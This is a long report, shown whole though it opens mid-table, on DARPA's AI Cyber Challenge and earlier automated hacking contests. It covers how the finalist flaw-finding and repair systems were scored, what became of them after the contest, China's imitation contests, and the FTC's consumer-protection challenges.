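| Xandra | GrammaTech and the University of Virginia | Proteus, which finds and repairs flaws | 4, on GrammaTech's word |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | Published code and a better angr | 1 for the whole system, 4 for angr |
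| Rubeus, Galactica, Jima, Crspy | Raytheon; Berkeley; Idaho; Georgia | No well-documented product | Not established |

In ForAllSecure's *Open Source Security Podcast EP. 151*, recorded two years after the contest, Brumley said that the company was commercialising some of the technology "but definitely not everything". He predicted that a self-defending computer would be on sale in roughly 10 to 15 years, which means by about 2033. If one does arrive by then, it may be based more on language models than on the systems that competed in Las Vegas.

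### China's Robot Hacking Games

The most direct imitators of the 2016 contest were in China. CyberScoop's *Huawei tried to acquire technology from the winners* reports that Huawei phoned and emailed American researchers after the final, hoping to acquire their systems. Chinese officials had followed the contest since 2014. Cary singles out Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a government think tank, who compared Mayhem's brief lead over some human teams at DEF CON to the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over a champion Go player. In 2017 Xu urged China to speed up its work on machines that repair, attack and defend.

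The first Robot Hacking Game took place in Wuhan later that year, with the same three tasks as DARPA's contest and the same style of decorated server racks. Three of its 22 teams came from abroad, and Cary says one of them was a 2016 finalist. According to one of his sources, a Chinese team simply copied code that an American contestant had published. That team lost to the National University of Defense Technology, a military academy.

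Cary counted at least seven of these competitions between 2017 and 2021, or at least a dozen if preliminary rounds are included. DARPA, by contrast, never planned a second Cyber Grand Challenge and divided the research among separate programmes. Cary thinks the field lost its focal point in the United States as a result.

Military involvement grew over the series. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, helped supervise the early contests through a bureau that also handles ordinary government cybersecurity, so its motives are unclear. In 2019 a university belonging to the branch of the People's Liberation Army responsible for hacking operations took on an oversight role. In 2021 a laboratory under the army's equipment department ran its own contest, which added a format in which an automated system supported two human players, much like the arrangement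 Shellphish had found by chance at DEF CON.

Government policy limited the prizes to about $50,000 for the winners, while private contests in China paid about $250,000. Cary argues that money mattered less because the Communist Party had declared the technology a priority, and a university or company that could take part but declined would have looked out of step with the Party.

None of this shows that anyone deployed a winning system. Cary infers that state hacking teams "stand ready" to adopt the tools, partly because the government had earlier taken a technique from a hacking competition and used it for surveillance in Xinjiang. Atlantic Council's *China Cybersecurity Technology & Innovation* describes a more modest use for hacking contests in general: spotting talented people for government and military work. In 2021, Cary judged that no complete system for finding, exploiting and repairing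 flaws yet existed, and that separate components would probably advance one at a time. He said the same of the American tools, which he found in use only "piecemeal", as specialised flaw-finders. Repair lagged in both countries, even though their incentives were very different.

### Contests that started nearer to the user

Other government contests have asked for something closer to a finished service. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran its Robocall Challenge in 2012 and 2013 to find ways of blocking illegal recorded phone calls. Half of the marks depended on whether an idea worked, a quarter on whether it was easy to use, and a quarter on whether it could be rolled out. The FTC announced that Serdar Danis and Aaron Foss had tied for first place among nearly 800 eligible entries and would split the $50,000 prize equally.

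The marks for rollout could favour entries like Foss's Nomorobo, which relied on an existing phone feature. Simultaneous ringing sends an incoming call to a second line as well as to the customer's own phone. Nomorobo answered on the second line, checked the caller's number against its lists and hung up on robocallers before the call could get through. A customer only had to switch the feature on. Foss launched the service in 2013, and it became a well-known call blocker. Danis's proposal met the same criteria and could in principle have run as an app, a device in the home or part of a phone company's service, but it did not become as familiar a product.

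The FTC ran the contest again in 2015. Ethan Garr and Bryan Moyles won $25,000 for RoboKiller, which later went on sale as a phone app. It relied on call forwarding, which the FTC noted was available on both landlines and mobile phones. The contestants kept the rights to their inventions, so they had a reason to build a business.

The results of the FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge are harder to trace. Three entries shared $35,000 in April 2024 for ideas to counter AI imitations of people's voices:

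- AI Detect, from the Maryland company OmniSpeech, uses an algorithm to tell real voices from synthetic ones.
- DeFake, from Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, adds tiny distortions to a recording so that a criminal cannot clone the voice in it.
- OriginStory uses sensors to pick up signals from the speaker's throat and mouth, then marks the recording as human.

The FTC called the challenge exploratory and invited policies and procedures as well as products. Its account ends with the awards, and it is unclear how widely any of the three has been used since. Two of them face an obstacle that Nomorobo did not. OriginStory would need the makers of recording devices to build it in, and DeFake has to be applied to a recording before a criminal gets hold of it. A fourth entry, from the established company Pindrop, received recognition but no money. Nextgov's *FTC names winners in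 AI voice authentication challenge* reports that it could already detect cloned voices in real time.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher, is probably the most widely used result of any government security contest. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited designs to replace the ageing national encryption standard. It offered no prize money, and entrants had to agree that anyone could use the winning design without paying royalties. Fifteen designs qualified, and cryptographers, including the rival designers, spent about two years publicly trying to break them. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and the next year made it a federal standard under the name AES. Federal agencies needed approved encryption for sensitive information, so companies that wanted to sell to them had good reason to include AES.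 Phones, web browsers and processors now routinely include it.

A mandate may not do the same for software repair. A cipher is a fixed algorithm, and NIST has left this one unchanged for 25 years, but a repair system has to keep up with changes in programming languages, build tools and now language models. Encryption also benefits from a single standard because the sender and receiver must use the same method, whereas two companies gain nothing by running the same repair tool.

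### What went with use

Research on prizes helps only partly here, because it mostly doesn't measure whether the resulting inventions were used. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) examines the annual competitions held by the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939. Prizes attracted many more entries and were associated with better patents, and medals mattered more than money. The effect on patents was clearest where the society rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule, which makes it less likely that the society was simply picking fields that were already flourishing.

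*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examined 9,661 software contests. Adding competitors reduced each competitor's effort but raised the chance of an outstanding entry, and the second effect was stronger when nobody knew which approach would work. This supports DARPA's decision to open its contests widely. The study did not check who was using the winning entries five years later.

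This section covers few cases, and successes are easier to find than failures, so the cases can suggest causes but not establish them. For the 2016 machines, having a buyer ready seems to have mattered most. DIU gave ForAllSecure users who would tolerate bad early versions, which prize money alone could not have provided. But a buyer also decides which part of an invention stays in use. Mayhem's self-healing first attracted the Pentagon, but military units then asked for its testing.

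Points for rollout probably helped Nomorobo, although Danis's entry earned them too. Customers could adopt both Nomorobo and RoboKiller through a phone feature they already had, without waiting for a manufacturer or changing how they worked. Mayhem's testing had a similar advantage because it could run alongside a programmer's existing tests and leave the decisions to the programmer. Automatic repair requires more trust because somebody has to let the machine change the program.

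Every lasting tool also had a maintainer. Companies with something to sell maintained Mayhem, Proteus and Nomorobo, while a laboratory maintained angr because it needed the toolkit for its own research. The maintainer therefore doesn't have to be a company, but somebody's own work has to depend on the tool. AIxCC's organisers tried to encourage such arrangements with their bonus for use in critical infrastructure. The FTC's judges had to guess in advance whether an entry could be rolled out, whereas the AIxCC teams had to demonstrate this before they were paid.

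## What became of the AI Cyber Challenge systems after August 2025

By December 2026, sixteen months after DARPA announced the winners, all seven AIxCC finalists had released their code, and five of the teams had found real flaws after the contest that were then fixed. There is little evidence of anyone else using the systems. The teams themselves did nearly all of the documented work, often with tools they had rebuilt or replaced since the contest.

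### The released code

DARPA's archive links to both the semifinal and the final version of each system, so level 1 is not in doubt.

Most of that code was no longer being maintained by May 2026. In slides for an OpenSSF event that month, Chin and colleagues labelled two of the seven code repositories archived (closed to changes by their owners), three inactive and only two active, under the heading "Open Sourced! But largely unmaintained". The labels may understate what the teams were doing, because Theori was by then working on a private product and Team Atlanta, to which Chin belongs, was putting its effort into the shared framework OSS-CRS. But anyone who downloaded one of the five archived or inactive systems would have had to maintain it themselves.

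### Why outsiders could not run them

Team Atlanta's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), described AIxCC as a move from laboratory demonstrations to deployable tools. Six months later, Chin and colleagues, including the team's leader, Taesoo Kim, reported that the winning system, Atlantis, could not run on a new project without the contest's own cloud.

That cloud ran on Microsoft Azure. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes (about 46 terabytes) of storage there. Its code also requested extra machines from Azure whenever it needed more computing power.

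Every team wrote its own spending controls, which are necessary because a single run can otherwise cost more than $1,000 an hour. Five of the seven teams built theirs around the same open-source gateway to language models, LiteLLM. Atlantis ran three copies of the gateway. Each team also wrote its own software to apply a patch, rebuild the program and rerun the tests.

Users can't easily learn which team's fuzzer or patch writer is best, because each system was built as a single unit and the contest scored only what each complete system submitted.

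The systems differed a good deal in how far their makers had adapted them by March 2026:

| Team | System | Separately built components | Can it run on one machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 9 or more | No |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 14 or more | Yes, in a later standalone version |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 1 | Yes, in a later standalone version |
| FuzzingBrain | FuzzingBrain | 4 | Yes, in a later standalone version |
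| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 53 | The team published a guide to doing so |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 16 | No |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 3 or more | No |

The three standalone versions show that it was an overstatement to call all seven systems largely unusable outside their original teams. According to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025), the company had tuned its laptop version to the AI budget of an individual project. When Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented the work again in August at WOOT, a security conference, they described "the majority" of the systems, rather than all seven, as largely unusable outside their original teams.

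### A shared framework

OSS-CRS finds no flaws of its own. It runs other people's systems and supplies the machinery that each team had built separately.

Suppose the maintainers of the photo program from the first section want to use it. Their project has to follow the format of OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects. This means that it needs a standard recipe for building the program and at least one harness. The maintainers then write a single settings file, which lists the systems they want and how many processor cores, how much memory and how many dollars each may use. After that they give three commands:

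- `prepare` builds the chosen systems' own tools, which the maintainers can reuse on other projects.
- `build-target` compiles the photo program in the form those tools need.
- `run` starts the search.

The systems exchange their results through a shared folder. If one of them produces a picture file that crashes the caption reader, the file goes into the folder, and another system can use it to try to write a patch. OSS-CRS applies the patch to a saved copy of the compiled program, rebuilds the parts that changed, and reruns the crashing file and the project's own tests. All requests to language models pass through one gateway, which rejects any that would take a system over its allowance.

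With this arrangement, teams can share one set of supporting software, users don't need the contest's cloud, and a fuzzer from one team can work with a patch writer from another. Converting three parts of Atlantis took a little over eight person-days, compared with two years of development. The obstacles therefore seem to have been more tedious than difficult, although people new to the code would presumably need longer. The developers left out a few parts, including one that had caused trouble on unfamiliar projects and had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the final.

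All three converted parts look for flaws. Chin and colleagues wrote a new component for repairs, called ClaudeCode, in which a language-model agent reads the crash report and drafts a patch. It is the only repair component on their March list of converted systems, although they say elsewhere in the paper that Atlantis wrote the patches. If the list is right, Atlantis's flaw-finding software was useful outside the contest before its repair software was, as happened with Mayhem.

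Chin and colleagues tested the framework on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, ranging from 3,000 to almost two million lines of code. Each run was limited to 24 hours on half of a 32-core machine and $50 in language model fees, so the fees totaled at most $400 if each project had one run. Atlantis found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them high-severity. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three and confirmed a fourth, but had not yet replied to the other six reports. The team reviewed every patch by hand before sending it.

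At WOOT in August, the team reported a lower total of seven flaws in six projects, one of them of high severity. The abstract doesn't explain the drop. Maintainers may have rejected some of the reports, or the team may have tightened its definition of a flaw. By then the team had also converted components from every finalist's system, which addressed one of the limitations it had acknowledged in March.

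The test shows that Atlantis can work without the contest's cloud and at low cost. But its own makers were still running it, so this counts as level 2. OSS-CRS works only on projects in the OSS-Fuzz format, so someone has to write a harness for any other project first.

OpenSSF accepted OSS-CRS in April 2026, and the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members, Added AI Security Resources* (2026) announced it as part of OpenSSF's "sandbox", the stage for young projects. OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, and according to Woeste it has accepted a third tool from the contest, whose transfer was nearly complete when she wrote. Georgia Tech lists mentoring, working-group meetings and publicity as benefits for OSS-CRS, but no funding for maintenance. For now, Kim's laboratory at Georgia Tech does most of that work, and it also wants to use the framework to compare systems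 in its research. Shellphish's toolkit angr lasted under a similar arrangement, so OSS-CRS's prospects may be better than its lack of a maintenance budget suggests.

### What the bonus fund paid for

DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in August 2025, the contest's only direct payment for work after the final. Early reports described it as a reward for adoption. Sabin (2025), in *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, wrote that teams would receive money only as they showed that critical infrastructure organisations were using the tools. The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) reported that the money would go to teams that had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects.

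In practice, DARPA paid teams for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a team proposed open-source packages to examine, and the agency reviewed the proposal, then tracked the team's dealings with the maintainers. A team could therefore earn the bonus by running its own system and getting repairs accepted, which is level 2 or 3, whereas the early reports had suggested level 4. ARPA-H's original wording, "infrastructure-relevant software", could cover both.

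Each of the seven finalists could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project. When the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams counted 83 vulnerabilities across more than 30 commercial and open-source projects, including Linux, Android and the databases SQLite and Redis. It is unclear how many of the 83 had been fixed by then.

DARPA awarded $830,000 and left $570,000 unspent. Each team could earn at most $200,000, so at least five teams must have received money. The limit of $10,000 per project is harder to reconcile with the total, because reaching $830,000 would take at least 83 payments and the flaws were in little more than 30 projects. Perhaps several teams were paid for the same project. Or the limit may have applied to each flaw, which would fit 83 payments of exactly $10,000.

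The bonuses were small next to the prizes. The full bonus was a tenth of what a team got for reaching the final, and if the limit was per project, a team would have had to find work that qualified for payment in at least 20 projects to earn it. The teams still found dozens of flaws in about seven months, and Carney says they have continued since the money stopped. So far, that counts against the prediction that the work would end with the bonus.

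### What the teams have found since

The teams' own totals don't add up to DARPA's 83 because they cover different periods and partly different work. The published record below excludes the real flaws that the systems found during the final.

| Team and tool | Found | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | 17 | 9 |
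| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | No total | No total, but some patches accepted |
| Theori, using Xint | No total | No total | No total, but at least one serious Linux flaw |
| Trail of Bits, using Buttercup | No total | No total | No total |

Neither Woeste nor Cybersecurity Dive gives any figures for Shellphish or Lacrosse.

FuzzingBrain has published the fullest account. Its totals date from February 2026, and Woeste later repeated them, so the true figures are probably higher by now. The team began in October 2025 and sent more than 40 reports in January alone. It picks widely used software, often with network-facing code, has a language model write harnesses for it, and usually fuzzes each target for 20 hours or more. Before reporting a crash, the team checks that its harness used the software properly, because a badly written harness can cause crashes that no real user would see. The team puts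 its false alarm rate at under 5%. If its checking is reliable, most of the 19 unconfirmed reports are ones that maintainers had yet to accept.

How quickly flaws were fixed depended heavily on the project. CUPS, the printing system used on Linux and Mac computers, fixed all six of the flaws reported to it. The maintainers of BlueZ, Linux's Bluetooth software, had acknowledged flaws but had not shipped a fix for any of the five on the list. The totals also mix serious and trivial problems. Judging by their names, two of the six CUPS flaws were in test code, which isn't used for printing. The team rated 22 of its 62 findings high or critical.

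FuzzingBrain's reports often include a patch, and the Apache Avro project, which maintains a format for storing and exchanging data, fixed three flaws by merging proposed changes. Maintainers may have written some of the 36 fixes themselves, so that total is only an upper limit on the number of automatic repairs accepted.

The 25 flaws Team Atlanta found were in varied software, including the programming language PHP and U-Boot, which starts up many embedded devices. Maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed another eight, for which fixes were in progress. 42-b3yond-6ug found 22 flaws, 12 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and related components and ten in ordinary programs. OpenSSF arranged for a kernel maintainer to advise the team on making its system more effective. The contest's rules had barred OpenSSF from giving competitors this kind of help.

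Theori made the best-known discovery of any finalist with its tool, Xint. In March 2026, Theori researcher Taeyang Lee used it to find Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in Linux since 2017 and let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. Theori (2026) says the search took an hour. Lee reported the flaw to the Linux kernel's security team, which worked on a patch over the following days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered*.

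Theori describes Xint Code, the tool Lee used, as proprietary. It is unclear how much Xint Code shares with RoboDuck, the system Theori released after the contest. Copy Fail is strong evidence that Theori, which placed third, can build a useful product, but it doesn't show that RoboDuck would have found the same flaw.

Theori's announcement, which it had used AI to help write, was less successful. In CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop*, Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said the result detracted from "technical reality". Defenders had to do extra checking to separate the real danger from the inflated language. Explaining a flaw to worried administrators is a different skill from producing the structured reports that AIxCC had asked its competitors to write for a scoring program.

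#### Trail of Bits without Buttercup

*Buttercup*, Trail of Bits' web page for its tool of that name, reports contest results and talks through November 2025 but gives no total for flaws found in real use. In June 2026, the company launched a much larger repair effort by other means. This project, Patch the Planet, is run with OpenAI and assigns dozens of engineers to work with open-source maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) credits OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber model and its coding agent, Codex, and does not mention Buttercup.

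In the first week the engineers proposed 64 changes across 19 projects, and maintainers merged 37 of them. By October, Trail of Bits had counted 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 codebases, 1,357 in a category it calls "reported + confirmed", and 466 merged fixes, more than ten times the number of fixes in the FuzzingBrain and Team Atlanta totals combined. The comparison somewhat overstates Patch the Planet's advantage, because it has far more people working on it and some of its early changes were new tests and features. To repair as much open-source software as possible, Trail of Bits chose a general model and a large staff over the system that had won it $3 million.

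Trail of Bits' engineers say that finding bugs is now the easy part, and that most of the work is confirming them, judging their severity, writing a patch the maintainer will accept and coordinating the announcement. They found that models rate everything as critical unless they are given the project's own rules about what counts as a security problem. Woeste draws a similar lesson from AIxCC. Maintainers were not interested in some findings from the final because the project had already told users in its documentation to expect that behaviour. She suggests that a system should read such documents before reporting anything.

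### What real use required

Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had to change their systems after leaving the competition. The systems had to find naturally occurring flaws, whereas DARPA had mostly tested them on planted ones. They also had to write reports for people to read and accept a wider range of inputs than the contest used. Chin and colleagues ran into the problem with inputs when they converted Atlantis and other tools. Tools that relied on the contest's preinstalled software versions and fixed file locations often failed on other projects. The researchers solved this by using the build process that each project's maintainers already kept working for OSS-Fuzz.

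The biggest rebuild was for medical devices. Trail of Bits is working with the US Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in these devices, which Cybersecurity Dive calls the biggest success so far with critical infrastructure. Michael Brown, the company's principal security engineer, says the project has fixed many vulnerabilities with the help of healthcare providers and their suppliers. AIxCC systems work from source code, but device software usually comes as compiled machine code, which language models read badly. Trail of Bits therefore built an entirely new system, presumably drawing on its experience from the contest.

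This work appears to belong to UPGRADE, an ARPA-H programme to help hospitals repair vulnerable equipment "in days instead of months". ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* lists ten teams, including ones led by Trail of Bits and Georgia Tech, and an initial commitment of up to $43 million, more than all the AIxCC prizes combined. UPGRADE uses flexible agreements that pay teams as they reach set milestones, rather than awarding prizes. Andrew Carney, who also ran AIxCC, manages the programme. Georgia Tech (2025) reported an award of up to $12 million for its own work, starting in January 2026, although the researchers are not necessarily those of Team Atlanta.

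Carney's AI Cyber Challenge attracted teams and showed what they could do on open-source code. For his other programme, UPGRADE, his agency wanted a tool for a particular kind of customer, and it chose its suppliers in advance and paid them in stages. Siemens Healthineers, which makes medical equipment, leads another of the UPGRADE teams, so at least one manufacturer is involved from the start. Mayhem had also needed contracts, from the Pentagon, to become a product.

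### Hospitals, utilities and other outside users

DARPA has also tried to find users for the contest systems. Sabin reports that by August 2025 the organisers had held regular meetings with more than 40 government agencies about using the technology. DARPA has since briefed several sector coordinating councils, through which industries such as healthcare discuss security with the government, and has introduced teams to individual operators and their suppliers.

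The results have been modest. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive in 2026 that it had signed agreements to look for vulnerabilities with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organisations. Tyler Nighswander, the Theori researcher who gave that figure, described the introductions as having "varying degrees of success" and the process as really slow. He gave three reasons why operators hold back:

- Some don't understand how an AI system would work in their environment.
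- Some think that their own security staff are enough.
- Some would like to try it but can't get the necessary permissions. Nighswander considers this the biggest limitation so far.

These explanations come from a supplier, and operators might give different ones. A water company that says it has enough staff may be worried about letting an outside firm examine its control software, or may doubt that it could install the repairs. Operators often run customised equipment on which patches are hard to test and may be impossible to install. Carney says he and the operators spend a lot of time discussing the systems' ability to check a repair, which every team had to develop for the contest. A hospital might find that ability more useful than another list of flaws.

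Theori has had an easier time with ordinary businesses. It sells Xint commercially and contracts with companies to evaluate their products, "quite successfully so far" in Nighswander's words. Trail of Bits has chosen not to commercialise Buttercup, because doing so would "fundamentally" change the company, according to Trent Brunson, its director of research and development. *ATLANTIS* noted that finalists would receive support for commercialisation, but of the top three teams only Theori seems to have a commercial product.

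None of these sources names an outside organisation that routinely runs one of the seven released systems. Theori's customers come closest to level 4, but the agreements Nighswander describes sound like a service in which Theori's staff look for the flaws, which would be level 2 with a paying client. Some private use may well have gone unreported. But open-source projects usually work in public, and OpenSSF would have good reason to publicise it if many of them had added OSS-CRS to their regular testing.

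Maintainers also have an easier alternative. In July 2026, OSS-Fuzz began offering patches from Google's own repair agent, CodeMender, as Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing*. The patches are offered to the same kind of project that OSS-CRS needs, and maintainers don't have to install anything.

The contest systems' harnesses have a better claim to routine use than the systems themselves. Once a project accepts a harness, OSS-Fuzz can keep running it on every new version of the code without the team's help. The CUPS maintainers were glad of the extra harnesses that FuzzingBrain wrote, according to Jeff Diecks on OpenSSF's podcast. Woeste describes a case in which AIxCC teams gave projects their harnesses before OpenSSF's helpers had finished checking the flaws from the final. By the time the reports arrived, some projects had already fixed the flaws, probably because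 the harnesses had found them again. Harnesses only find flaws, so this is another case of the testing part of a contest system outlasting the repair part.

Some fixes have certainly been released to users. FuzzingBrain found an overflow in simdutf, a text-conversion library inside Node.js, which runs many websites. The maintainers released a fix in version 7.7.2. Major Linux distributions had also issued patches for Copy Fail before Theori published the details. Since both fixes went out through ordinary updates, they have very probably reached level 5 on many computers, but nobody has published a count for either. Attackers were exploiting Copy Fail within days of the announcement, so some machines evidently still lacked the patch. For medical devices, Brown mentions "many vulnerabilities" but gives no number of hospitals or devices.

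## How closely the contest tasks resembled real software maintenance

The organisers of the AIxCC final used real programs and imitated how developers work on them. But most of the flaws were artificial, and no team had to persuade a maintainer to accept its work. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can handle a large, awkward codebase, but weaker evidence that a maintainer would want what it produces.

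### What the systems had to do

The tasks arrived through GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, and each imitated an event there. A full scan simulated a new release, and the system had 12 hours to search the whole project. A delta scan simulated a proposed change, and the system had six hours to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. DARPA's rules give the example of a new configuration setting that switches on faulty code already in the project.

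The organisers sent out 13 alerts like those automatic code checkers produce, five of them false, and the systems had to judge which were true. A system could link its proof, its patch and any alert about the same flaw into one report, called a bundle.

Zhang and colleagues count 16 full scans and 32 delta scans among the 48 tasks that could earn points. The 24 projects ranged from libexif, a photo library of about 16,000 lines, to Wireshark, which has 4.9 million. The tasks came in seven batches, with several running at once. The teams had three unscored practice rounds, but during the final they could not touch their systems for about 143 hours. The systems had little internet access beyond approved language models.

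Every scored project followed the OSS-Fuzz format and so came with harnesses. A flaw counted only if an input passed through one of those harnesses caused a crash. Detection tools built into the test versions also forced a crash for some flaws that would not otherwise cause one, such as a program running a command supplied by an attacker.

### Scoring one repair

A proof earned up to 2 points, a patch up to 6, and a correct verdict on an alert up to 1. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline. A correct bundle earned half the combined points of its proof and patch, plus up to 3 more if it included an alert, and an incorrect bundle lost points. The organisers then multiplied a team's total for the task by a factor based on r, the share of its submissions that were accurate:

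```
time factor     = 0.5 + time left / (2 × time allowed)
accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)^4
```

If the photo program from the first section were one of the projects, and a delta scan contained the change that adds the caption reader, the system would have six hours to work on it.

| Submission | Sent after | Time factor | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof: a picture with a 500-byte caption | 1.5 hours | 0.875 | 1.75 |
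| Patch: reject captions over 64 bytes | 3 hours | 0.75 | 4.50 |
| Bundle linking the two | Any time before the deadline | n/a | 3.13 |
| Total | | | 9.38 |

An instant answer would have earned 12 points and a last-minute one 6. If the system also sends three patches that fail to stop the crash, only three of its six submissions are accurate. The accuracy factor is then 0.9375, which lowers the score by about 0.6 points to 8.79. Spending another hour on the good patch would have lost 0.75 points. The system therefore scores higher by sending three bad patches than by taking an hour to make sure of the good one, though most maintainers would prefer that it took the hour.

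The penalty is much steeper for a system that is usually wrong, taking about 40% of its points at 20% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers wanted to discourage spam without discouraging experiments. According to Carney's slides, only 44% of Theori's submissions were correct, compared with 89% for Trail of Bits. Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits before the penalty, but losing 16 points dropped it to third place, which paid $1.5 million less than second. Under a harsher rule that multiplied each team's score by its overall share of correct submissions, Shellphish, at 95%, would also have overtaken Theori.

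The organisers were stricter about the patches themselves. They tested each one against every proof of the same flaw, including other teams' proofs and the organisers' own, whereas in the semifinal a patch had needed to stop only one proof. A patch that rejected only captions of exactly 500 bytes would have failed as soon as a rival submitted a picture with a 300-byte caption. In *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), published during the practice rounds, Trail of Bits expected this testing to favour patches that address the root cause over ones that filter out a particular input.

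The organisers also ran each project's own tests, and sometimes extra ones. A patch that broke a test earned nothing but did not count against the team's accuracy, because the team's system might not have had that test. This seems fair, since projects commonly run their tests automatically on a proposed change, so a maintainer would quickly see the failure. Wrong patches could still pass all these checks.

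### The realistic and the artificial parts

The 2016 machines worked on programs written for the contest, on what *ATLANTIS* calls a "contrived computer architecture". AIxCC instead used source code that people depend on, including its build problems. For example, one version of Wireshark took more than eight minutes to build on a 128-core machine. The AIxCC systems also had to submit patches as ordinary source-code changes, the form developers would review.

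The earlier contest was closer to real use in that its machines ran their repaired programs as live services, under attack, and lost points when the programs slowed down or stopped working. Nobody used the programs that the AIxCC systems repaired, and the scoring did not consider how fast they ran.

#### The planted flaws

The organisers wrote most of the AIxCC flaws by hand and modelled them on past ones. They wanted new flaws because a language model might have seen an old one, along with its fix, in its training data. A few were real flaws that the organisers found while preparing the tasks or took from unreported OSS-Fuzz results.

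Stenberg was not impressed by the six flaws planted in curl. He had heard that the general idea was to reintroduce old, genuine flaws, and he did not know why the organisers hadn't done this for curl. Three were nearly identical, each in code supporting an invented network protocol, one of which was called "totallyfineprotocl". Another was in code that did not account for leap seconds. He thought many current tools would find the six flaws, though he had hardly looked at the other projects.

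The organisers do seem to have reused an old flaw in at least one of those. Zhang and colleagues list a task based on a July 2013 version of Log4j, a Java logging library. The flaw in that task let an attacker inject an expression for the library to evaluate. It looks very much like Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in 2021, and any language model in the contest would have been trained on a great deal of text about it.

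All seven finalists failed on two of the three near-copies in curl, which Stenberg had thought straightforward. Zhang and colleagues say an input could reach the faulty lines only after passing through encryption or similar arithmetic, which the language models kept getting wrong. The flaws could still be straightforward for a person reviewing the change, who could see the bad line and delete it without building an input that reached it. Most of the finalists' systems wrote patches only for flaws they had proved, so they had to get the arithmetic right first.

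Some planted flaws had artificial features that made them easier. At least three, including one of the curl near-copies, were backdoors that a system could repair by deleting them. They were marked with the word "flag", a convention from hacking games.

#### Conditions a maintainer would not have

At least three-quarters of the scored tasks contained a planted flaw. Most changes to a real project contain no vulnerability, so a tool that checks every change should usually report nothing. A false-alarm rate that barely mattered in the final could make such a tool intolerable to maintainers within a month.

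The delta scans were also easier to search than they might have been, because in the final the organisers planted flaws only in small changes. Those changes ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, while the genuine changes included without planted flaws ran from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. Small changes are still a normal thing to ask a tool to review.

The organisers supplied harnesses, which most software lacks, and so spared the competing systems the substantial job of writing them. Writing a harness means deciding which parts of a program an attacker could reach. The organisers also included five unscored research tasks without harnesses, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest should require systems to write their own.

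Restricting the contest to C and Java left out much modern software, including anything written in Python or JavaScript. Requiring that a flaw cause a crash excluded many more problems. For example, a clinic's website might let patients see each other's records by changing a number in the web address. For the clinic, this may be a worse flaw than most of those in the final, but it would have been out of scope because nothing crashes.

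Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, a total of about $2,500 per task. The seven teams spent about 38% of their combined budget, and five of them used less than a quarter of their language model budget. They still averaged nearly $1,000 per team per task. Team Atlanta spent twice that, while Lacrosse, whose system stopped early, spent about $150.

The hardest of these gaps to close is the lack of a maintainer. DARPA's rules provide for a human review of patches after the round, to check for quality and cheating. A maintainer also has to maintain the code afterwards, and might want the patch in a different style or decide that the feature isn't worth keeping. The alerts came closest to requiring this kind of judgement, since maintainers spend much of their time deciding whether warnings deserve attention. Yet a correct verdict on an alert earned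 at most 1 point, compared with 6 for a patch, because the organisers considered such verdicts partly subjective. Even the best system judged only 10 of the 13 alerts correctly. Three teams' systems could confirm an alert but never reject one, and Team Atlanta's wrongly confirmed two of the five false alerts.

### What simpler tools could do

Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the 63 planted flaws required a sophisticated system to find. They first tried plain fuzzing, running several fuzzers in parallel with shared inputs, and compared the results with what the seven finalists had found. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

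| Language | Planted flaws | Found by plain fuzzing | Found only by the finalists | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

A technique that uses no language model therefore found more than half of the flaws, and three-quarters of those in C. The organisers had intended this for some projects. In shadowsocks-libev, a tool for getting around internet censorship, they repeated one mistake five times in one function to see whether systems could tell similar flaws apart and repair them all. But the flaws this technique found also count towards the headline figure of 86% of flaws found. A maintainer whose project uses OSS-Fuzz would probably have heard about many of them without any contest system.

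The AI's contribution is clearer from the other 29 flaws, of which the finalists found 22. Most of these were in Java, which prevents the usual memory errors, so the organisers planted other kinds of flaw. For instance, an attacker might write a forbidden file path in unusual Unicode characters that the program later converts into ordinary ones. Random changes to an input almost never produce such a path, but a language model can read the conversion code and work out which characters to use. The same ability helped with PDF forms and spreadsheets, which a program rejects unless their structure is right. The best evidence that language models made the difference comes from FuzzingBrain, which added only language models to basic fuzzing and found several flaws that fuzzing had missed.

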